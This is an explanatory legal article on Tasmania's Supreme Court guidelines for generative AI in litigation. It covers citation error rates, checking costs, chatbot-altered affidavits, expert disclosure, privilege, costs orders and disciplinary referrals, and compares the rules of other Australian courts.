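The 2 per cent rate is an assumption. At the 6.57 per cent that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, the chance of at least one invented or mismatched case rises to about 74 per cent, and a submission contains 1.3 such cases on average. Even the best rate in their study, 1.23 per cent, gives a 22 per cent chance of at least one. An unchecked submission of this length would have a 95 per cent chance of containing none only if the tool got no more than about one citation in 390 wrong.

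Real errors probably cluster rather than occur independently. A chatbot that has no genuine case to cite on an obscure point may invent several, and Charlotin's entries for May 2026 include filings with five or six fabricated cases each. If errors do cluster, fewer submissions contain errors, but each of those contains more of them. An author who finds one invented case should therefore distrust everything else the tool wrote in that document.

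Spot checks work badly at this scale. If one citation in a list of 20 is false, a solicitor who checks five at random has a one in four chance of finding it. Citing fewer cases works better, and judges seldom need three cases for a point when one is enough. At the GPT-5.1 rate, a submission with eight citations has about a 42 per cent chance of containing a false one, and it takes less than half as long to check as a submission with 20.

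### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Liu and colleagues note that lawyers in several American cases have blamed lack of time for failing to check AI citations. The table estimates how long an experienced solicitor would take to check a submission with 20 citations, ten quotations and 40 statements of fact. The minutes are rough assumptions.

| Check | Minutes each | Number | Total minutes |
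| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the case and match its details | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Read the passage and decide whether it supports the point | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| Compare the quotation word for word | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Look for later decisions and amendments | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Trace the fact to the file | 1.5 | 40 | 60 |
| All checks | | | 320 |

The checking takes five hours and 20 minutes in total. If the same submission would take 14 hours by hand, including the research, and three hours to draft and edit with AI, then AI saves 11 hours of drafting and the checking uses almost half of that. The solicitor still finishes five hours and 40 minutes sooner. Half of the checking time is spent reading cases, which a solicitor working by hand would also have to do.

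If the passages are long and each takes 20 minutes to check instead of eight, checking takes another four hours and the saving shrinks to an hour and 40 minutes. On a short submission about familiar law, where the solicitor already knows the authorities, AI may save no time. A litigant without a lawyer will be slower at every step and may have no access to a subscription service, so he would do better to cite only cases he has read, even if there are just three.

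A junior can do the checking, but someone senior has to supervise it. In *Murray*, the court found that inadequate supervision had contributed to the false footnotes. If AI still saves time after the checking, the client should benefit, and the Law Society of NSW advises firms that bill by the hour to reflect the time AI saves in the bill.

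## Affidavits, expert reports and telling the court about AI use

An affidavit or expert report can have correct citations, dates and sums and still mislead the court. A judge can look up the law to check a submission, but has no independent record of what a witness saw or how an engineer reached an opinion, and has to trust that the document is that person's own. According to Carolino, the guidelines list affidavits and expert reports among the riskier uses of generative AI. Carolino mentions no ban on using it for either.

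Some lawyers were using AI to draft evidence well before the guidelines appeared. In a March 2025 survey that drew 128 responses from Western Australian lawyers, those who litigate named affidavits and witness statements among their main uses of AI. None reported using it for expert reports. The Law Society of Western Australia reported these results in *Supreme Court of Western Australia* (2025), a submission to that court.

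### When a chatbot improves a witness's account

In this invented example, a man types an account of a colleague's accident into his phone:

> I was stacking boxes in the next aisle. I heard a bang and went round. He was on the floor holding his back and the forklift was right there. I think it was still moving. One of the drivers told me later the brakes had been playing up.

He asks a chatbot to make it suitable for an affidavit and gets this back:

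> At the time of the incident I was working in close proximity to the plaintiff. I observed the forklift, which had defective brakes, strike the plaintiff and cause him to fall, injuring his back. The forklift remained in motion after the impact.

The second version is much worse evidence, although the English is better. The man was in another aisle and saw no collision, but in this version he swears that he watched one. It also leaves out "I think", which showed that he was unsure whether the forklift was moving. A driver's later remark about the brakes now reads like something the witness seems to know first-hand, so the judge cannot tell that it is hearsay, which the rules of evidence often exclude.

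A language model can make these changes for the same reason it invents cases. It produces likely text, and in a typical written account of a forklift accident, the witness saw the forklift hit someone. The man may well sign the new version because it sounds like what a court wants. The other side's barrister can then expose the error by asking where he was standing, and the judge may doubt the true parts of the affidavit too.

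Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026), anyone who makes an affidavit represents that it reflects their own recollection, knowledge or experience. The Supreme Court of Western Australia goes further and requires the witness's own words. Few affidavits have ever fully met that standard, because solicitors usually draft them, and many contain wording the witness would not use. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) reports that a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, accepted that many of the concerns about AI and witnesses overlap with existing principles on preparing and testing evidence.

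A solicitor who notices a gap in a witness's account can ask about it, and would breach the conduct rules by suggesting false evidence. A chatbot may fill the gap without asking, and the witness may be using it at home without telling any lawyer.

*Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) describes the working group's final report, which recommends that witnesses of fact declare that they did not use an AI tool that generated or influenced the substance of their statement. The declaration would concern the statement's content and would not rule out any particular tool. A witness could use a program to correct the spelling of "forklift", but not to change "heard a bang" to "observed the forklift strike".

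A Tasmanian solicitor can apply this test without waiting for a rule. The solicitor should interview the witness before anyone opens an AI tool, keep the notes or recording, and use software only for spelling, numbering and layout. The witness should then compare the final text with the original account and remove anything they could not defend under questioning.

An early record of the witness's account can also help keep the evidence usable if the witness later prepares with AI. Legal Futures reports on an English rape trial in which the only prosecution witness had done so. The witness's phone held a summary of their recollections and a mock cross-examination with suggested answers. The trial judge halted the prosecution, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision, partly because the witness had given a recorded interview long before using AI and the jury could examine the AI documents.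 The appeal judges still wanted witnesses "firmly discouraged" from preparing this way, and said that in an extreme case a court might have to consider excluding the evidence.

### What the expert code requires

Courts hear from experts because they need their judgment, so the main danger is that software has supplied it instead. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) describes *Cornwall Council v M*, an English family case in which an independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot to produce a parenting assessment, assessments of potential kinship carers and a later addendum. The judge, who found that AI had influenced a significant part of the expert's report, could not give the evidence considerable weight.

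In Tasmania, experts should disclose their use of AI in line with their obligations under the Expert Witness Code of Conduct. The Council of Chief Justices of Australia and New Zealand adopted the code on 21 October 2015, according to its *Expert Witnesses*. The Supreme Court of Tasmania brought it in with Practice Direction 1 of 2016, dated 5 January. Under rule 516 of the court's rules, a party who plans to call an expert at trial must serve the expert's report with a signed statement in which the expert acknowledges having read, understood and complied with the code. An expert who conceals something the code requires in the report has therefore also signed a false statement.

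The Council adopted the code seven years before ChatGPT appeared. The code contains no separate duty to disclose AI use, but several of its general duties still apply.

The duty to assist the court impartially is the broadest, and it overrides any duty to the paying party. The Supreme Court of the Northern Territory's *Expert Reports* (2015) reproduces the same code, which states that an expert "is not an advocate for a party". An engineer who asks a chatbot to make a report more favourable to the client breaches this duty, even if the engineer discloses the request.

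The code also requires experts to state the facts and assumptions behind each opinion, the reasons for it, and any literature or other materials they used to support it. If the engineer read an AI summary of 2,000 maintenance records instead of the records, the opinion rests on the summary, and the engineer has to make that clear in the report. If the engineer later finds that the summary left out a brake repair and changes a material opinion as a result, the code requires a supplementary report.

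Experts must also identify the person who carried out any test or investigation they relied on, and say how far they have accepted another person's opinion. An expert could argue that neither duty covers a chatbot's analysis because a chatbot is not a person, but a judge would probably reject that argument, since both duties exist to show the court which parts of the opinion came from elsewhere. In any case, experts must declare that, to their knowledge, they have not withheld anything significant that they regard as relevant.

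None of this covers a spelling correction. It is less clear whether an expert must disclose that AI turned their rough notes into finished prose. The Federal Court requires disclosure if the use might reasonably be expected to affect whether the evidence is admissible or how the court uses it, and a Tasmanian expert could sensibly apply the same test. The finished prose can sound more confident than the notes, so it is safer to disclose the use. Two sentences are often enough: "I used an AI tool to sort the maintenance records by date. I read every record I rely on, and the opinions and reasoning are my own."

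The expert should settle this with the solicitor before starting work. In November, according to So, the English High Court judge Joanna Smith, who co-chaired the Civil Justice Council's working group, advised experts to tell their instructing solicitors if they intend to use AI, even if their instructions do not mention it. The solicitor can then object, for example if the tool is public.

### The disclosure rule for everyone else

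Other court users do not need to certify whether they used generative AI to prepare a document. They have to disclose it if asked, and be ready to explain which tools they used, how they used them and how they checked the result.

"If asked" is open to some argument, because Carolino's account of the guidelines does not specify who may ask. A judge plainly can, and an opponent could ask by letter and, if the other side refuses to answer, invite the judge to ask.

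The rule does not allow lawyers to stay silent about a document they know is misleading. A solicitor who discovers that a chatbot has changed a witness's evidence must correct the affidavit before filing it, even if no one ever asks about AI.

### A record that answers the court's questions

Williams, Roe and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?*, advise lawyers to record the AI tool, the prompts (the instructions they typed) and the outputs. These records show which tool they used and how, but not that anyone looked up the cases, so the lawyer also needs a record of the checks.

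The record need not be long. A discussion paper from 2024, attached to the Law Society of NSW's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Court of Australia* (2025), considers it unnecessary to track every step of legal research, since most research platforms now include AI, and recommends high-level records instead. An entry for a written submission might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
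| Document | Plaintiff's submissions on liability, filed 2 December 2026 |
| Tool | The firm's closed drafting tool, with training and human review switched off |
| Use | 27 November: first draft of paragraphs 9 to 24, from R. Singh's outline |
| Material entered | The outline and the filed pleadings; no medical or subpoenaed records |
| Checks | 1 December: R. Singh opened all eight cases on AustLII, read the cited passages, compared four quotations word for word and traced 19 facts to the file |
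| Corrections | Removed one case that did not support paragraph 14; corrected the date in paragraph 20 |
| Approved by | M. Tran, supervising partner, 1 December |

The corrections are the most persuasive part, because they are hard to produce without doing the checks. A firm whose records never show an error will look as if it fills in the form without checking. Singh should write the entry on the day of the checks, since a judge will give less credit to one he reconstructs after a complaint. The paragraph numbers are useful if the firm also works in Victoria, where court users must be able to identify which parts of a document AI produced.

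A litigant without a lawyer can keep a similar record on paper, noting the chatbot's name, the date, what they asked it to do and which cases they then read.

### Whether prompts and outputs are privileged

A prompt can reveal more than the document it produces. For example, a solicitor who asks an AI tool to find the weakest points in a client's case creates a written record of her concerns, which could help the other side.

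No Australian court appears to have ruled on whether prompts are privileged. A solicitor who used a closed tool has a good argument that they are. Section 119 of Tasmania's Evidence Act protects the contents of a confidential document prepared for the dominant purpose of giving a client legal services for a court case, even if nobody sent it. The solicitor therefore doesn't have to show that the chatbot is a lawyer or that typing into it counts as a conversation with one. The same argument covers drafts the tool produced, but not the version the solicitor files. The argument is weaker for a public tool.

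Answering the court's questions should not put the privilege at risk, because the tool's name, the task and the checks reveal little or nothing about the legal advice. Handing over the whole prompt history is riskier, because under section 126 of the Act a party who loses privilege in one document can also lose it in others needed to understand the first. The firm should keep the prompts on the client's file and the log separate from them, and write the log on the assumption that the opponent will read it. A solicitor who deletes the prompts after the other side has asked for them will face much more serious consequences than a dispute over privilege.

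Experts have less protection. In *ASIC v Southcorp* (2003), the Federal Court explained that a party who serves an expert's report ordinarily waives privilege in the instructions and documents that influenced it. An expert's prompts could easily fall within that principle, so experts should be prepared for a barrister to read them aloud in court.

Ordinary witnesses who consult a chatbot on their own, as in the English rape trial, will usually have no privilege to claim. Lady Justice King, one of the appeal judges in that case, warned that complainants who use AI may expose their online activity to wider and more intrusive investigation.

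### The argument over routine disclosure

Tasmania's rule relies on someone asking about AI use. Some courts and lawyers would prefer people to volunteer the information, mainly because it helps a judge interpret the document. In its 2024 guidelines, which the Law Society of NSW quotes, the Supreme Court of Victoria encouraged litigants without lawyers to name any AI tool they had used, so that the judge could better assess how much law they knew. A litigant who files ten fluent pages on the limitation of actions may be unable to answer a simple question about them, and a judge who knows he used AI can explain the procedure to him more carefully.

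The Federal Court also says disclosure gives it information for reviewing its practice note. Tasmania's judges have promised regular reviews too, but under their rule they will mostly hear about AI when something has gone wrong.

Routine disclosure might also deter carelessness, since a person about to sign a statement on AI use may check the document first. This effect is probably small, because the same person already signs the document, and some lawyers have signed submissions containing invented cases.

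The clearest case against routine disclosure comes from Western Australia. In February 2025, Justice Robert Mitchell of the state's Supreme Court invited comments on a proposed practice direction, according to the Law Society of Western Australia's *Artificial Intelligence Practice Direction* (2025), the covering letter to its submission. The Law Society opposed mandatory disclosure but not all guidance, and 81 per cent of the lawyers in its survey wanted the court to issue some kind of direction.

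The Law Society argued that disclosing every use of AI in a large case could cost enough to cancel out the savings from using it. It also feared that a judge might view a witness's evidence, or a lawyer's work, with suspicion merely because it came with a disclosure statement. It thought cross-examination was a better way to explore how a witness had used AI.

Its survey also suggested that many lawyers do not realise that their everyday tools already contain AI. A lawyer could therefore verify every line of a document and still face serious consequences for failing to disclose an AI feature she did not know about. But if every lawyer discloses AI use in every document to be safe, the judge learns nothing from the disclosure.

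The Law Society's best argument was that a disclosure statement does not protect the court from inaccurate documents. An invented case is still false if the lawyer discloses AI use, and an accurate submission does no harm if it lacks a disclosure. This seems to me right in substance for legal submissions, because disclosure can at most explain an error that verification would have prevented.

 The judge can test a submission against the published law, whoever or whatever wrote it.

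The court's final guidelines require lawyers and litigants to disclose their use of AI in preparing any materials when the court directs it "or where otherwise necessary or appropriate". The Law Society of Western Australia's *Court information* lists an article from its journal, *Brief*, titled "New AI guidelines provide clarity but disclosure catch-all causes concern". The concern is easy to understand, because the wording leaves a lawyer to guess what a judge will later consider appropriate, and only the lawyer suffers if the guess is wrong.

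The court does not appear to have replied publicly. The disclosure duty follows a ban on using AI in ways that may mislead others about who did the work or how they produced a document, and it begins with "accordingly", so a lawyer could argue that it applies only where silence would mislead. That reading would exclude most routine drafting, but lawyers would still have to decide on their own when silence would mislead, so Tasmania's duty to disclose "if asked" is much easier to follow.

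Relying on judges to ask about AI use works less well for evidence, because a polished affidavit doesn't raise suspicion the way an invented citation does. Cross-examination can't always reveal the use of AI either, since judges decide many preliminary applications on affidavits alone. The English working group drew a similar distinction, rejecting declarations about AI for most court documents but recommending them for witnesses of fact and for experts.

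Tasmania's expert witnesses already have a code that covers many of the same points, but its ordinary witnesses have neither a code nor a declaration about AI. The Law Society of NSW has suggested a declaration in which witnesses affirm that the evidence is a record of their own knowledge, which avoids the problem of defining AI. An affidavit already implies this, so the declaration would add little to the law, but it might prompt a witness to reread a revised affidavit before signing it.

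## What the court can do when the guidelines are not followed

According to Carolino, if anyone produces a document for the court without following the guidelines, the court may give the document less weight or disregard it, adjourn or dismiss the case, or make an order for costs, and the case may be delayed. Lawyers face two further risks. A judge may order them to pay costs personally, or refer them to the Legal Profession Board of Tasmania, the statutory body that investigates complaints about the state's lawyers.

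Judges had all of these powers before the court issued the guidelines. Some come from legislation or the court's rules, and others from its inherent jurisdiction. Inherent jurisdiction is a superior court's power to control its own proceedings and the lawyers who appear in them, even without a statute that grants it.

### What can happen to any court user

A judge can give a document less weight without any special power, because weighing evidence and argument is an ordinary part of judging. In *DPP v Khan* (2024), a sentencing case in the Australian Capital Territory, the judge thought a language model had helped write a character reference for the offender, and gave the reference little weight. The judge couldn't tell how much of the praise was the writer's own, although it may have been sincere.

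In a jury trial the jurors weigh the evidence, so a judge who distrusts an affidavit or report has to warn them about it or exclude it. Section 135 of Tasmania's Evidence Act lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger that it will mislead, confuse or waste time substantially outweighs its value as proof.

Disregarding a written submission is equally simple, and the party can usually still argue the point aloud. Losing a pleading is worse, because a party without one has no stated case. The Federal Court, for example, refused this year to accept the insurance pleading called "AI slop". Rule 82A of the Supreme Court of Tasmania's rules requires a registrar to ask a judge for directions if a writ looks frivolous or abusive on its face. That might stop a claim based on an imaginary statute, but registry staff are unlikely to notice one false case in an otherwise normal document.

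Courts adjourn cases routinely, but dismissal is a drastic step. It can end a sound claim because of one faulty document, and the client may not have known that the lawyer used AI. A judge would normally let the party replace the document first, and consider dismissal only if nothing arguable remained or the party kept disobeying orders. Dismissal would not work as a sanction against the defence in a criminal trial, because it would end the prosecution.

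Delay can cause harm even when nobody intends it as a penalty. In *DPP v GR* (2025), the defence lawyers for a teenager charged with murder in Victoria filed submissions with invented citations and a made-up quotation from a parliamentary speech. The judge's staff could not find the cases, and the hearing finished a day late.

Rule 57 gives judges discretion to order costs in civil cases. Under rule 69, a winning party may still have to bear costs it incurred unnecessarily, such as those of a wasted hearing. Rule 9 allows a judge to act without waiting for the opponent to apply. Under rule 52, a party who applies for extra time to file a corrected document normally pays for the application.

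These rules apply only to civil proceedings, although the guidelines also cover criminal ones. In a criminal case, the judge's power to order costs must come from other legislation or the court's inherent jurisdiction. In either kind of case, Australian courts order witnesses and other non-parties to pay costs only in limited circumstances. The party who called the witness is usually the one harmed, because the judge no longer believes the evidence.

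### Whether breaking a guideline is punishable in itself

Failing to follow the guidelines is probably not a breach of the court's rules. The Supreme Court of Tasmania's *Supreme Court Amendment (Scale of Fees) Rules 2026* (2026) show how the court makes binding rules. All seven judges signed them, on the recommendation of a Rule Committee and under a named section of the Supreme Court Civil Procedure Act 1932. The registrar countersigned them, and they took effect when the Gazette announced them. The AI guidelines, by contrast, were attached to a circular. Rule 14 allows a judge to set aside proceedings that do not comply with "these rules", and the guidelines are not among them.

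Carolino reports that the consequences apply when court users fail to follow the guidelines, court orders or court directions. An order is much more serious than a guideline, because disobeying an order can be contempt of court. If a judge orders a litigant to disclose by Friday which chatbot he used and he refuses, the judge can punish the refusal. If he lies in his answer, he has misled the court, which was already wrong before there were guidelines on AI.

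The outcome depends on the duty the lawyer owed and the harm that followed, not simply on whether the lawyer followed the guidelines. A solicitor who files an AI draft without checking it has ignored the guidelines, but if every citation happens to be correct, she has wasted nobody's money and there are no costs for a judge to make her pay. Another solicitor, who never uses AI, might cite a non-existent case he copied from a carelessly written article. He has not breached the guidelines, but he may have to pay for the wasted hearing.

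The guidelines can serve as evidence of what that duty required. The Parliament of Tasmania's *Legal Profession Act 2007* (2007) defines unsatisfactory professional conduct to include work that falls short of the competence and diligence the public is entitled to expect of a reasonably competent lawyer. The definition does not mention AI, but the Board can now cite the guidelines to show what a competent lawyer would have checked.

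### When the lawyer has to pay

Tasmania's rules give the court two ways to make a personal costs order against a lawyer. Rule 60 applies when a lawyer's neglect causes a hearing to be delayed or adjourned. The judge can stop the lawyer from recovering costs and can make the lawyer personally liable for "the party's costs". Read literally, that phrase means the costs of the lawyer's own client, so the rule may not help an opponent who attended court unnecessarily.

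Rule 61 is broader. It covers costs incurred improperly or without reasonable cause, and costs that became useless because of a lawyer's undue delay, misconduct or default. The judge can require the lawyer to show cause, which means explaining why the judge should not make an order. The order can cancel the lawyer's fees and make the lawyer repay the client whatever the client has had to pay the other side.

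The client must receive notice of this and may need independent advice, since it is now in the client's interest to blame the lawyer. The judge can also send the question to a taxing officer, the court official who assesses legal bills, and authorise the Legal Profession Board to take part in the inquiry. The Board may therefore become involved before anyone has complained.

A third source of power is the court's inherent jurisdiction, which allows it to order the lawyer to pay the opponent directly. The Law Society Journal's *When can a personal costs order be made against a solicitor* describes this power in New South Wales, where the courts also have a statutory one. The Journal's *Play the ball and not the player* stresses that the threshold is high and that courts make these orders only in clear cases.

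Citing an invented authority is probably a clear case, because no lawyer can reasonably defend relying on a judgment that doesn't exist. Overstating a real case looks more like an ordinary mistake in argument, since lawyers can reasonably disagree about what a judgment means. Judges do not usually order lawyers to pay costs personally because they lost an argument. The same article warns against seeking personal costs prematurely, so an opponent who can't find a case should first write to the lawyer who cited it and ask for a copy.

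### What a lost half-day costs

The rules include a scale of fees, which the taxing officer uses to work out how much one side can recover from the other. A new scale has applied since 29 July, according to the Supreme Court of Tasmania's *Circular to Practitioners No. 9 of 2026* (2026). The example below uses the previous scale, which dated from October 2022, so it only estimates the amount under the current one. The estimate is probably a little low, because almost every fee rose at each revision listed in the Supreme Court of Tasmania's *Scale of Practitioners’ Costs* (2025), which gives the rates back to 1993. Most fees rose by 7 to 8 per cent in 2022.

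Suppose a defendant's solicitor files a submission that cites three invented cases. The plaintiff's solicitor spends four hours looking for them, writes two letters asking for copies, and drafts a short affidavit about her searches. She attends a half-day hearing, which the judge adjourns when it becomes clear that the cases do not exist, and then has to read a 3,000-word replacement submission.

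The old scale allowed between $194 and $423 an hour for a solicitor's attendance, depending on the difficulty of the case and the solicitor's experience. The table uses $300 an hour, on the assumption that the taxing officer allows the searches at the same rate.

| Wasted work | Quantity | Rate | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searching for the cases | 4 hours | $300 an hour | $1,200.00 |
| Attending the hearing | 3 hours | $300 an hour | $900.00 |
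| Special letters | 2 | $60.20 each | $120.40 |
| Drafting the affidavit | 500 words | $17.40 per 100 words | $87.00 |
| Reading the new submission | 3,000 words | $8.20 per 100 words | $246.00 |
| Total | | | $2,553.40 |

The total is $1,811.40 at the lowest hourly rate and $3,414.40 at the highest. If the 2026 revision raised every fee by 8 per cent, the middle figure is about $2,760.

The defendant's solicitor could also lose her own fees for the day. If she would have charged her client for five hours at $400 an hour, her loss would rise to about $4,550. If the plaintiff had hired a barrister, and the taxing officer allowed $2,500 for the wasted appearance, the total would be about $7,050. The judge might order indemnity costs, which cover nearly everything the opponent reasonably spent, rather than the usual scale amount.

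The fee for writing the false submission may also be disputed. At $17.40 per 100 words, a solicitor would earn $522 for drafting 3,000 words. But the Supreme Court of Tasmania (2019) has explained that this fee is for applying the solicitor's mind to the document, not for the physical act of writing. A taxing officer could reasonably refuse the fee for pages that a chatbot wrote and nobody checked.

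The order would be worth much less if the plaintiff had no solicitor. Under the High Court's decision in *Cachia v Hanes* (1994), litigants who represent themselves cannot recover costs for their own time. A plaintiff who spent two days in a library looking for three cases that did not exist might recover only the cost of photocopying and bus fares.

### From referral to sanction

A judge who refers a lawyer to the Board has decided that the conduct deserves investigation, but has not found the lawyer guilty of a disciplinary offence. The judge will normally send the Board the document and any judgment about it, and the Board then makes its own decision.

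Clients and opponents can also complain, using a set form and without paying a fee. According to the Hobart Community Legal Service, the Board first considers whether the complaint has substance, and will not act on one that is frivolous, vexatious or misconceived. A complaint based on a judge's account of a lawyer citing a case that nobody can find should easily pass that test. The Board can sometimes resolve a complaint through mediation, although that suits a dispute over fees better than a false statement to a court.

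If the complaint has substance, the Board investigates. It will want to know how the lawyer produced the document, what checks followed, who supervised the work, and how the lawyer reacted when someone noticed the error.

The Board can dismiss the complaint after investigating it. One ground in section 451 of the Act, quoted by the Law Society of Tasmania, is that there is "no reasonable likelihood" of a finding against the lawyer. Otherwise, the lawyer may face a finding of unsatisfactory professional conduct or the more serious finding of professional misconduct. Professional misconduct includes a substantial or consistent failure to reach a reasonable standard of competence and diligence, and conduct showing that the lawyer is not a fit and proper person to practise.

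Citing a single invented case and admitting it at once would probably be unsatisfactory professional conduct. Citing invented cases repeatedly, or lying about one, could easily be misconduct.

The Board can take some disciplinary action itself, but if it decides that a lawyer may be guilty of professional misconduct, it must prosecute the lawyer in the Legal Profession Disciplinary Tribunal or the Supreme Court. The judge who made the referral does not decide the Board's case, but another judge of the same court might. The court has seven judges, enough for one to refer a lawyer, a second to hear the case and three others to hear an appeal.

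An appeal can lead to a more serious finding against the lawyer. In 2022 a single judge found a solicitor guilty of unsatisfactory professional conduct for offering a settlement on condition that the other party withdraw an assault complaint or stop cooperating with the prosecution. The Full Court replaced this with a finding of professional misconduct, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Tasmanian lawyer accused of pressuring woman to drop assault charges*.

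Sanctions range from a reprimand to fines, restrictions on practice, suspension and, for the worst conduct, removal from the roll of lawyers. Neilson (2026), in *Tasmanian lawyer reprimanded for controversial briefing letter*, reported a case near the lower end. In June the Tribunal reprimanded a criminal lawyer for unsatisfactory professional conduct and ordered him to pay $10,000 in costs. In a letter, he had tried to persuade an expert assessor of his client's opinions, including that the other party was a sociopath. The case did not involve AI, but a lawyer who asks a chatbot for a persuasive letter to an expert could get a similar one.

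The lawyer and the Board cannot settle the result between themselves. The Law Society of Tasmania describes another case, in which a lawyer had accused a colleague, without reasonable grounds, of misleading a court and procuring a bankruptcy by fraud. The lawyer and the Board agreed on a finding of professional misconduct but accepted that the Tribunal could make other findings and orders. The Tribunal did find misconduct.

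Disciplinary action also becomes public, which may harm a sole practitioner in a small city more than a fine would. The Legal Services Commission's *Legal Profession Board of Tasmania* notes that the Board must keep a register of disciplinary action taken by itself, the Tribunal and the Supreme Court.

The disciplinary process can take years, even for lawyers who are cleared. Australasian Lawyer's *Tasmanian Supreme Court’s Full Court denies appeal of disciplinary ruling* describes *Wang v Sheehy*, in which a man complained in January 2022 about the lawyer who had represented him in a family property case. The Board dismissed the complaint 14 months later. The Tribunal also saw no reasonable likelihood of a finding against the lawyer, and the Full Court dismissed the client's appeal in 2026.

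### What has happened to lawyers elsewhere in Australia

No Tasmanian court appears to have penalised a lawyer for filing invented authorities. The known incident in Tasmania involved the Parole Board, so decisions by federal and mainland courts are the best guide to how Tasmanian judges might respond.

The case lawyers cite most often is *Dayal* (2024). In July 2024 a Victorian solicitor gave a judge of the Federal Circuit and Family Court a list of authorities in a family law dispute. Neither the judge nor her staff could find the cases. The solicitor admitted producing the list with an AI feature in his legal software without checking it. He apologised without reservation and paid the other side for the wasted hearing.

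The judge referred him to Victoria's legal regulator anyway. She accepted that he was sorry, but thought it was in the public interest for the regulator to know about such conduct because lawyers were increasingly using these tools. A lawyer who apologises and pays promptly may therefore avoid a costs order but still be referred.

In August 2025, about 13 months after the hearing, the regulator changed the solicitor's practising certificate so that he could no longer run his own practice, work as a principal or handle clients' money in trust. He can still practise, but for two years he must work as a supervised employee, and he and his supervisor must report to the regulator every quarter. For someone who owned a firm, this is a far heavier penalty than the cost of one hearing.

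A Tasmanian case might reach a similar result through a different process, because the Law Society of Tasmania issues practising certificates and the Board handles complaints.

In *Valu v Minister for Immigration* (2025), a lawyer asked ChatGPT for a summary of relevant cases, thought it read well and put it into his submissions. The cases did not exist, nor did some passages he had attributed to the tribunal whose decision he was challenging. He blamed lack of time and poor health. The judge referred him to the New South Wales regulator at the end of January 2025. Stidston noted in *NSW Supreme Court’s new rules for AI in legal practice* that a referral over ChatGPT citations coincided with the start of that state's court rules on AI.

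The lawyer in *JNE24 v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship* (2025) used Claude to find authorities and then asked Microsoft Copilot to confirm them, but four false citations still reached the court. The judge ordered him to pay the minister's costs of $8,371.30 personally and referred him to the Legal Practice Board of Western Australia.

The Federal Court treated the individual lawyer more leniently in *Murray v Victoria* (2025), the native title case with the false footnotes. It ordered the law firm to pay the other parties' wasted costs on an indemnity basis, but did not refer the junior solicitor who had prepared the footnotes. That seems fair, because the firm was in the best position to prevent the error.

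Judges treated candour as the main mitigating factor, followed by remorse, payment of the other side's costs, further training and inexperience. They had some sympathy for lawyers who were ill or under pressure of work but did not excuse them, since a lawyer who has no time to check a case can choose not to cite it. They viewed the conduct as worse when a lawyer made several false citations, wasted public money or gave the judge an incomplete explanation.

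It is hard to predict whether a judge will refer a lawyer. The solicitor in *Dayal* did almost everything right after his mistake and still lost his practice, while the firm in *Murray* only had to pay. Part of the difference is that the solicitor in *Dayal* was a principal responsible for his own work, whereas *Murray* concerned the work of a junior. But a good deal depends on the judge, and Tasmania's guidelines, as Carolino reports them, do not specify when a referral should follow.

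### Litigants without lawyers

The Board has no power over people who represent themselves. Ordering them to pay costs "personally" would add nothing, because any party ordered to pay costs already pays them personally. When self-represented people have cited invented cases, judges have mostly disregarded the cases and issued a warning.

In *Luck v Secretary, Services Australia* (2025), the Full Court of the Federal Court removed a false citation from its account of a self-represented litigant's argument so that AI systems would not repeat it. In *May v Costaras* (2025), the New South Wales Court of Appeal discussed at length the problems with a respondent's AI-assisted submissions, which included a case that did not exist. But the Chief Justice did not personally criticise the respondent, who had been doing her best to defend her interests and had admitted using AI when the court asked.

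This leniency has limits. In July 2026 the judge told the man who had put "blind faith" in an AI "legal expert" that he had come close to contempt. An opponent who pays a solicitor to search for cases that do not exist loses the same amount whether a lawyer or a self-represented litigant cited them, and rule 57 allows a Tasmanian judge to order a self-represented litigant to repay it.

Penalising a litigant is difficult when he has no money or doesn't know that the chatbot could be wrong. A judge will probably ignore the first false case, explain the problem and point to the guidelines. If the litigant later files another one, he can no longer claim that nobody told him, and a costs order becomes much more likely.

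## Working across Australian courts with different AI rules

Tasmanian lawyers often file outside the state's courts. Divorces and challenges to visa decisions go to the Federal Circuit and Family Court, disputes over federal benefits go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, and a commercial case may belong in the Federal Court or another state's courts. Each has its own rules on AI, so a document that complies with Tasmania's guidelines may break them. The sharpest conflict is over affidavits, because New South Wales prohibits lawyers and witnesses from writing them with generative AI.

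### The instruments in force

The federal rules all date from 2026. The Federal Court of Australia issued its practice note on 16 April. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia followed on 29 May with a practice direction, which its *Practice and procedure update* (2026) summarises. The Administrative Review Tribunal (2026), which reviews federal government decisions, issued its direction on 20 August and applied it to pending cases as well as new ones.

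On 14 May the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) replaced its 2024 guidelines with a practice note, SC Gen 25. The state's County Court soon issued a similar one, according to Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI* (2026). South Australia's guidelines have applied since 1 January. The Supreme Court of Western Australia's guidelines are undated.

The New South Wales practice note, SC Gen 23, is the oldest and least settled of the group. The Supreme Court of NSW issued the current version on 28 January 2025. The Chief Justice opened a review that November, in a statement circulated as the NSW Bar Association's *Use of Generative AI* (2025). The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's list of court instruments, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), still marked the note as "currently under review" on 9 June 2026. The court does not appear to have published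 a replacement, so the January 2025 version is the one to follow, but a lawyer filing in Sydney should check the court's website first.

The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) and the Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2026) both adopt SC Gen 23 as amended. Any change the Supreme Court of New South Wales makes to it will therefore apply in both courts, and those courts will not need to issue anything new.

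The UNSW list has no entry for the High Court, the Australian Capital Territory or the Northern Territory. Unless those courts have issued AI rules since June, a lawyer who files there has only the general duties to follow.

### The rules side by side

The table compares Tasmania's guidelines, as Carolino reports them, with six other instruments.

| Court or tribunal | What users may enter | AI in evidence | Disclosure | Consequences |
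| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasmania (Carolino) | Caution with confidential, suppressed or private information | Caution; no reported ban | If asked; experts follow their code | Less or no weight, adjournment, dismissal, costs; personal costs and referral for lawyers |
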